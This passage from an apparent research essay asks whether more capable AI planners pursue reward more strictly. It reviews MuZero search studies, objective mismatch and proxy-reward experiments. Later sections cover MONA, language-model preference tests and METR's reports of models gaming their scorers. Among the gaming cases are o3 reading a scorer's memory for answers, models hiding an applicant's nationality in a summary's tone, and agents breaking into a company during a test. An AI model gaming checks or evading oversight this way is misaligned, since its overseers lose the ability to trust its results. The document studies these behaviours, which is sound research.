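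Herd could still reply that imagining the children's grief hurts now, and that the woman may refuse in order to end that feeling, even if she knows she would soon forget it. The researchers could test this by telling some people that they will take a harmless sedative before deciding, so that thinking about the family won't upset them. If they still refuse, the pain of imagining isn't the reason. If they accept, people choose by how a plan feels when they think about it. That would make them more like Byrnes's value planner than like someone adding up future reward, and adding it up more accurately would not change their choice.

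## Controlled experiments on artificial agents that plan

Researchers can read a planning program's reward from its logs, so they don't need proxies such as salary or reported happiness. They can also change the program's world model or its search and leave the rest alone. These experiments are good evidence about whether better planning brings more reward, the first sense of "more strictly". They are much weaker evidence about the third sense because the score is usually the whole task, as in the laboratory games.

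### How AlphaZero and MuZero plan

AlphaZero combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that has learned from earlier games. For any position, the network recommends some moves over others and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program repeats a short cycle:

1. It follows moves it has already examined, favouring those with good average results and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
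2. When it reaches a move it has not examined, it adds the resulting position to its tree and takes the network's estimate of that position.
3. It uses the estimate to update the average result of every move on the way there.

After a set number of cycles, the agent plays a move the search examined often. Training then adjusts the network to recommend the moves the search ranked highest and to predict how the game ended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of loop, in which search produces better training targets and training improves the next search.

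AlphaZero needs the rules of the game. MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns its own model instead. One part of its network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The remaining part recommends actions and estimates the value of a hidden state. Training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen. It only pushes the network to predict the rewards that arrived, the moves that the search preferred, and this target for the value:

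$$z_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}v_{t+n}$$

Here $v_{t+n}$ is the search's estimate of the value $n$ steps later. With a discount rate of 0.9 and $n=2$, rewards of 1 and 0 followed by a position with an estimated value of 10 give a target of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1.

MuZero scores an imagined future by adding the rewards it predicts along the way to a learned estimate of the reward still to come, so Herd's second premise is true of it by design. But its model learns only what helps to predict rewards, values and moves, so a robot built like MuZero might predict no reward from a shortcut that never affected its reward in training.

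### How much search a program needs

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested what search contributes to MuZero. They trained versions of the program that used tree search for some purposes and not for others. The eight tasks included Go on a small board, three tasks of controlling a simulated body, several video games, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

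| Where the program uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead, for training targets only) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. A program trained with search could stop searching, act on its network's first recommendation, and keep about nine-tenths of the improvement over an untrained network. When Hamrick and colleagues tested the fully trained agents with and without search on seven of the eight tasks, search added only 7.4 percentage points. Searching at the moment of decision helped a lot in only two of the eight tasks, Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

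This complicates Herd's first premise, that capable systems will predict what an action would lead to before they take it. Here, planning mostly served to train better habits, and the program then relied mostly on those habits. But the final test used tasks the program had practised, and Herd's premise concerns new situations.

The search didn't have to be deep either. When the researchers limited the tree to two imagined steps during training, the program still did reasonably well in Go and Sokoban. In Minipacman, a small maze game, deep trees made it perform worse. Unlike a planner that heavily discounts future rewards, MuZero with a two-step search still accounts for the distant future, because it scores the positions where the search stops with a value function that estimates later rewards.

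Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents far more search than the agents had used in training. With 625 simulated lines of play per decision, instead of the standard 10 to 50 for these tasks, the median score fell by 4.7 points. Errors in the learned model may have added up, as the theory of long horizons predicts. To check, they replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors. The median gain from extra search was then only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with scores that more than doubled, but the simulator gave the agent information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

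Breadth-first search, another kind of search, did much worse than following the network's recommendation without any search, even with the perfect simulator. It examines every action, including ones that the network would hardly ever recommend. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search give each action one score from the value function, and the program takes the action with the highest score. The value function had been trained mainly on positions that the program tends to reach, and its errors were probably larger elsewhere. Because the search tries every action, it will find the positions that the value function most overrates, which is another example of the optimiser's curse.

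An agent has usually never tried taking over its own reward signal either, so even with a perfect world model it could greatly undervalue or overvalue doing so.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in new surroundings. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then moved them to mazes of another type. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and sharply reduced the score beyond that. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

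These results concern the first sense, how much reward the agent obtains. Better planning increased reward, but the gains shrank quickly and it sometimes reduced reward. The researchers studied one algorithm on single tasks that were mostly predictable, and they suspect that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated reasoning. Search may help much more on tasks that require harder reasoning.

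### Better predictions and worse control

MuZero's designers trained its model to predict reward. Many other programs learn a model by predicting what will happen next, and then use a separate procedure to find the actions with the most predicted reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that these are two different optimisation problems:

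$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{i}\log p_{\theta}(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\qquad\qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

On the left, training chooses the model's settings $\theta$ to make the observed next states $s'_i$ as likely as possible. On the right, the controller chooses actions to maximise reward over the next $T$ steps. Reward doesn't appear on the left, so training penalises an error that ruins the plan no more than any other error of the same size.

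Lambert and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot, the half cheetah. Higher accuracy on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but they found no clear trend when they measured accuracy across the whole range of possible situations. A model can predict the cart's behaviour well in general and still be wrong in the few states that the controller passes through while balancing the pole.

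They then deliberately altered a good cart model that had earned a reward of 176. An optimiser adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the model's score for predicting the controller's own runs improved slightly. The result shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one, because the researchers searched for it. In another of their experiments, a milder version of the problem arose without deliberate changes to the model. When they trained cart models on data from the whole range of situations, reward and accuracy peaked at very different points in training.

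The mismatch is worse when the model is too small to capture everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts video images. The model can reduce its average error most by predicting the large, steady background accurately, even if it loses track of a small moving object that matters for control.

Researchers have tried several remedies. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data close to the best course of action, which helped when there was little data but required knowing that course in advance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the model and the policy on a single objective, so that improving either one raises a lower bound on the expected return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys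 several families of solutions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still describes the problem as often tolerable for an agent with a single task but critical when the environment changes.

MuZero avoids part of the problem because its model is trained to predict reward and value. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that when researchers also trained the model to reconstruct observations, changing the weight on reconstruction produced no clear trend in playing strength in Go or in the Atari game Breakout. Hamrick and colleagues had similarly found that training on observations made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall pattern of their results.

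Herd's argument combines two abilities that these experiments separate, predicting the world and estimating expected reward. An agent can get better at predicting the world without getting better at estimating expected reward. The experiments measured next-state accuracy and reward obtained, so they bear directly on the first sense and only indirectly on the second.

### The search for pathology in tree search

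In 1980, Nau proved that searching deeper with minimax can lead to worse moves. It took much longer for anyone to examine whether the Monte Carlo tree search used in AlphaZero and MuZero suffers from the same pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that it can under an extreme setting of the search, and their experiments also covered ordinary settings.

They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When it is the winning player's turn, at least one move always keeps the win. Each other move turns the win into a loss with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. At a rate of 0 no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1 every move but one loses. They created 500 games for each combination of settings and let the program examine between 10 and 100,000 positions before its first move.

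At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse choices, regardless of the number of available moves, the method of scoring positions or the amount of exploration. The program could choose well after examining 100 positions but worse after 10,000. At 0.9, the effect appeared mainly when there were many moves and the program spread its search widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

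To see whether real games are this unforgiving, Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess engine, Stockfish, to judge about 20,000 positions in each of several samples. Between 40% and 50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Deeper into the game, most positions were either very forgiving or very unforgiving. This makes pathology in chess conceivable, but the critical rate varies during a chess game, unlike in the artificial games. Monte Carlo search showed few signs of pathology in the older artificial games where researchers had first found it in minimax, although memory limits kept those games small. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether pathology occurs in real games, and advised users to plot performance against search effort before relying on a program.

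Winning is the reward in these games, so this is again evidence about the first sense. It shows that more thinking can reduce reward even when the rules in the planner's model are exactly right.

### Planning without a built-in world model

The programs described so far were built with a model and a search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network built with neither. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. It was trained on 250 million moves with a model-free algorithm, and it processes each position three times before moving. Networks of this design had already behaved like planners, for example by solving more puzzles when given extra time, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

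Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The definition requires predictions but no separate world model.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

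When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the decoded plan became a better prediction of its later actions. The agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time appeared during training together with the internal plans.

A plan that probes can read might still have no effect on behaviour, so the researchers tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added to its internal activity the patterns that the probes associated with never using the short route and with starting on the long one. When they added these patterns in the network's last layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing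 levels by the long route. With patterns from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests on examples of routes that changed. The researchers also found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

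"Model-free" therefore describes how an algorithm trains a network and doesn't settle how the trained network decides. Gwern's bandit also suggested this. The result matters for Turner's argument about model-free training because a critic can no longer assume that such training produces only habits, and has to ask what the resulting planner scores when it compares plans. Bush and colleagues didn't look for an internal estimate of reward. The concepts they found are about where the agent and the boxes will go, which would fit a state planner. But in Sokoban, an agent that plans to put boxes on targets and one that plans to get reward would make the same plans. The extra puzzles solved after a pause are evidence for the first sense only.

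### More capable agents and a flawed reward

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens to such a proxy reward as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents separately on the true reward. They measured capability mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

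| Task | What the proxy rewarded | What larger networks did | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars joining a highway | High average speed | Stopped the joining cars | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Public health and the economy, without political cost | Imposed restrictions before infections were visible | Fell suddenly |
| Blood glucose control | Low medical risk, without the cost of treatment | Gave more insulin | Fell, without a sudden change |
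| The video game Riverraid | Surviving while shooting little | Flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints | Did not fall |

Stopping a car can raise the average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars on the highway travel at 20 metres per second. If an eleventh joins at 15, the others slow to 18, and the average is (10 × 18 + 15) / 11, or about 17.7. If it stops on the ramp, the average is (10 × 20 + 0) / 11, or about 18.2. The agent therefore gets more reward by stopping the car, even though the people in it never arrive. Agents with smaller networks let the car join instead.

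For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size. For the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower it. But with one of these four, a Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, true reward moved with the proxy early in training and then fell as training continued. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have seen little cause for concern. True reward also tended to fall when Pan and colleagues gave the agent finer control of the car, or more infection tests in the epidemic task.

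The severity of a failure can depend on whose reward is treated as the true one. In the glucose task, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of a dangerous episode, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Pan and colleagues therefore counted the result as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, though a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network.

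The experiment tests Herd's claim only indirectly, because the agents learned by model-free methods and a larger network is not necessarily a better planner. It supports the first sense, since abler agents often collected more proxy reward. But it doesn't show that they preferred reward to the thing being rewarded. The proxy rewarded average speed, and the agent raised it. A state planner that cared only about average speed would also have stopped the car. The gap in these tasks is between what the designer wanted and what the designer rewarded.

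### Shortening the horizon over which reward counts

Google DeepMind researchers later varied foresight itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action earns nothing by itself but makes a later cheat possible. Ordinary training gives the early action credit for the later reward. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces all later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action looks:

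$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_i+A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

The clearest test is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, which has two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push only one box into the hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per move, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box enter the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can get both into the hole. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 moves and the cheat takes 20. The intended solution is then worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and the cheat 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

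Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behaviour by value iteration, an exact method that uses the true rules of the grid world, and changed only how many steps of future reward the agent counted. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. The shorter horizon therefore brought less reward but more of what the designer wanted. In theory, a shorter horizon can bring more reward when the agent plans with a faulty model, but here the model was perfect.

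In the main version of this test, the approval came from a policy that already did the right thing, so a one-step agent unsurprisingly followed it. The versions with random errors in the approval are more informative. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all when there were more errors, but even with large errors, there was still a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the cheat.

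The experiment is good evidence that a longer horizon helps an agent find ways of getting more reward that its designer didn't want. It doesn't show that the agent preferred reward over the task, the third sense, because the agent still earned each point by pushing a real box into the hole. A state planner that wanted as many boxes in the hole as possible would also block the camera, which would otherwise stop it after the first box. The value-iteration agent also maximises reward by construction, so its behaviour can't show what kind of planner training tends to produce.

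Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in two short tasks for language models. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, while the version trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but wrote better programs. In the other, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Ordinary training led it to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the cheating returned when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, because approval that depends on real outcomes again gives the early step credit for the later cheat.

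The method doesn't stop one-step cheats, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to the tests, and it gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more reward, even with a perfect model. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and chooses the first path, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end is sure to get the most reward.

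*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid world and examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection disappears. It also explains why MONA needs both of its parts. A short-sighted agent can still stumble on a cheat that earns immediate reward, and a far-sighted agent can plan to influence the overseer's approval. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that, for language-model agents that write code, the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real task grew from 26.4% at 10 steps of work to 57.8% at 100, though more steps give an agent more attempts as well as more room to plan.

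## Language models: tests of choice, and cheating on scored tasks

The designers of AlphaZero and MuZero decided what those programs would maximise, but nobody writes such a rule into a large language model. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers adjust it using human ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score. Researchers have to infer from its answers how it weighs outcomes, if it does so at all.

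### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any liking for the first one. They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$. The choice between $x$ and $y$ depends on the gap between the two averages, measured against the combined spread:

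$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\qquad\qquad \text{chance of choosing }x=\Phi(d)$$

The standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ converts the gap $d$ into a probability. If $x$ averages 1, $y$ averages 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The utilities predicted the answers of more capable models better, and those models' answers were also more consistent. The largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

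Mazeika and colleagues next offered lotteries. A model that gives \$100 a utility of 2 and getting nothing a utility of 0 should give a 50% chance of \$100 a utility of 1. The gap between the lottery's utility and this average shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their probabilities. This is evidence for part of the second sense of "more strictly", choosing by an accurate total.

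The results on choices over time fit a strict optimiser less well. The return in reinforcement learning discounts each further step by the same factor. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that more capable models followed a hyperbolic curve more closely and the constant-factor curve less closely. Suppose a model divides a sum $n$ months away by $1+0.1n$. It prefers \$1,000 now to \$1,080 next month, because the later sum is worth only \$982 to it. But it prefers \$1,080 in 13 months to \$1,000 in 12, because they are worth \$470 and \$455 to it now. After 12 months it would switch to the \$1,000, a kind of reversal that people also make.

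None of these outcomes is a reward in the technical sense. A model with consistent preferences about kayaks and poverty resembles the state planner, which scores the world and ignores the register. More capable models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Hibbard's theorem would predict this for an agent that judges the future by its present utility function. An agent that cared only about its reward signal would have no reason to protect its views about anything else.

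### What a forced choice can hide

The utilities come from questions that don't allow a model to call two outcomes equally good. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares two ways of asking about such trades. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it consistently valued lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

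Other models often take the neutral option too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that their preference was equal or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, individual models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the questions and placed them in long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. But none of these changes allowed a neutral answer, so the checks don't address the objection. If a model consistently favours one outcome when forced to choose, that could matter if it ever had to make such a choice, but it is poor evidence that the model would pursue that outcome when it could pursue neither.

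Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about flights, restaurants and consumer products. The answers depended more on the model than on the wording, which partly supports what Mazeika and colleagues found about wording. However, the models disagreed considerably even about the most popular options, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of more capable models converge.

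The remaining inconsistencies are also in dispute. The formula above treats every contradiction as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this by holding the prompt and the order of the options fixed, and found that contradictions persisted in patterns that a single ranking with noise doesn't explain. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with amounts of money. If a model estimates that a person would pay \$30 for a lamp and \$20 for a mug, it should also estimate that \$10 would make up the difference in a swap. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers, though the questions concerned someone else's preferences rather than the models' own.

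A single ranking can still predict most choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and its utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The other 5.6% could still contain structured contradictions. More seriously, as the paper's title suggests, a ranking that predicts a model's answers may not predict what the model will work for.

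### Gambles: the reasoning models calculate

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. If planning ability makes an agent choose by expected value, these models should choose this way more than conversational models, which answer directly.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the sums were gains or losses, and whether the models had to explain their choices. The correlation with the agent's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was low partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart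 from expected value.

The reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers whatever the order or framing, while the conversational models' answers changed easily with both. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models with different training, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning probably explains the difference. Size mattered too, but larger models behaved more like both the ideal agent and people.

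In some versions of the test, Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities, such as "70% chance of \$100", with a list of 20 or 100 past results. The conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models then moved much further from expected value, while the leading reasoning models moved less. Many models chose better with 100 results than with 20, so lack of room for the list did not cause the worse choices.

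An earlier experiment shows how a model can go wrong when it learns from results. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had two small 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times and showed them the results of both options after each choice. Each model played once with its history in the chat and once with the full history listed again before each choice. A group of 110 people played the same games.

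| Risky option (the safe one always pays 0) | Average payoff | Models chose risky | People chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, otherwise −10 | −0.1 | 74% to 90% | 71% |
| 90% chance of −1, otherwise +10 | +0.1 | 14% to 49% | 28% |

Both groups acted as though the rare result would not happen, as people did in the experiments by Mason and colleagues. The explanation is simpler for the models. Across all the games, between 78% and 91% of their choices matched whichever option had paid more in the previous round, against 67% for people. A player who always chooses that option will take the first gamble about nine times in ten, since the loss of 10 seldom comes up. This error has nothing to do with vivid outcomes. The models avoided the gamble right after a large loss, but one round later the loss had mostly stopped affecting their choices.

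*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins \$2 if that happens on the first toss, \$4 on the second, \$8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds \$1 to the expected payoff, because half of \$2, a quarter of \$4 and an eighth of \$8 are all \$1. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play.

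Of the 28 models, 26 also named a finite price at the usual setting for randomness, with a median of \$10. Huang and colleagues then stopped the game after 20 tosses, which limits its expected payoff to \$21. This time 26 of the models followed the expected value. Many models would therefore pay more for the shorter game even though it offers fewer prizes, which no strict optimiser of expected money would do. They seem to have calculated when the sum had a convenient answer and otherwise given a price that sounded reasonable.

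Switching reasoning on and off in the same kind of model gives a cleaner comparison. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) did this for several model families and found that models obeyed the basic axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned first. It examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. With reasoning on, the model switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. It weighted outcomes nearly in line with their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion. But it almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds, even when they were no worse on average.

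The model's apparent preferences were also easy to change. When a prompt asked it to take on even a mild fear, it never gambled, but in its reasoning it calmly discussed the emotion it was supposed to show. This suggests that it had been maximising money because it took that to be the task. The dollars in all these experiments are imaginary, and training on mathematics problems rewards a model for correct answers. A model trained this way may treat a choice between \$5 and a 10% chance of \$100 as another mathematics problem, and choose the gamble because its expected value is \$10.

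Tests of older models show that better prediction can occur without stricter valuation. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on two kinds of question from research on human bias. On questions about beliefs, such as how to interpret evidence, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models more often gave the typical human answer, which broke the rules of expected utility. Claude 2 gave that answer to one question in six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

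In that study, the visual salience of a share's price chart also had more influence on larger models' investments. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught the models human preferences, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. Later reasoning models choose much more like calculators, so the trend in preferences did not last. The way developers trained the models probably caused that trend, and training may also explain the later change.

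A model can also choose rationally using an inaccurate estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks, then let them decide which to attempt for profit. Their decisions were roughly rational given the odds they had reported. But a model that put its chances at 80% when they were really 40% would accept bad offers even if it decided rationally from that estimate.

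### Errors that scatter

In the lottery tests, reasoning makes models more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report something that looks like the opposite. They ask whether capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. To find out, they run a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error in two:

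$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose a model writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and it passes 60% of the time. Its average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below perfect, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.40, and the incoherence, which is the variance as a share of that total, is 60%. A model that made the same mistake every time would have an incoherence of zero.

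Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made a model reason longer or take more actions. When the researchers split a model's attempts at a single question at the median length, the longer half was also much more incoherent, although its average score was similar.

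Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

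The simplest objection is to measuring incoherence as a ratio, variance divided by total error. In the example with one test, a model that passes with probability $p$ has a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, so the incoherence is $p$. If the model improves from passing 60% of the time to passing 90%, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but its incoherence rises from 60% to 90%, even though it is now a better optimiser by any ordinary standard. Errors can therefore become more incoherent while a model pursues a goal more strictly, because the measure describes only the remaining failures.

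This arithmetic can't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, since their average scores were similar. A model's uncertainty may cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistent answers. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to make answers inconsistent by itself. Averaging several attempts also helped, with variance falling in proportion to the number averaged, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with another attempt.

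Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scores matched what they wanted, a further limit that matters more for the third sense of "more strictly" (preferring reward to the rewarded thing). They point out that bias has two sources, a model's failure to do what training rewarded and the designer's failure to reward the right thing. When the reward is badly chosen, they expect the second source to dominate as models improve. Their measure wouldn't show this on a coding task, because a program that cheats its way past every test has zero error.

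### Cheating on scored tasks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for this kind of cheating in its own tests. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, and in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, which asked for a faster version of a training script, o3 did so in every run. In another task, where it had to speed up a program, o3 searched the memory of the running scorer for the correct answer and returned that.

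How often a model cheats depends on both its tendency to cheat and its opportunity to do so. On RE-Bench, o3 could usually read the scoring code, while on HCAST it often knew little about how METR would score it. The difference between 0.7% on HCAST and 30.4% on RE-Bench therefore doesn't measure how much more it "wanted" to cheat on research problems. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the worst cases, because when METR asked o3 afterwards whether the user intended such behaviour, it said no.

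By June 2026, models were cheating often enough to make their ability hard to measure. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Any plot of cheating against ability therefore depends heavily on whether cheating is counted as ability.

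In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

### Three explanations of one cheat

Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, finds the file of test cases, and writes a program that stores the expected outputs instead of sorting. It might have wanted the reward that training gives for passing the tests, or it might have wanted to pass them for its own sake. Or the trick may have worked in training, so that the model now uses it out of habit whenever it sees a test file. The behavioural selection model implies that training can favour all three, because they produce the same program.

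If more capable models cheat more, that doesn't favour the first explanation, because they are better at finding the file whatever their motive. Even a model's written reasoning about the grader doesn't settle the question, since a student who only wants to pass also thinks about the examiner.

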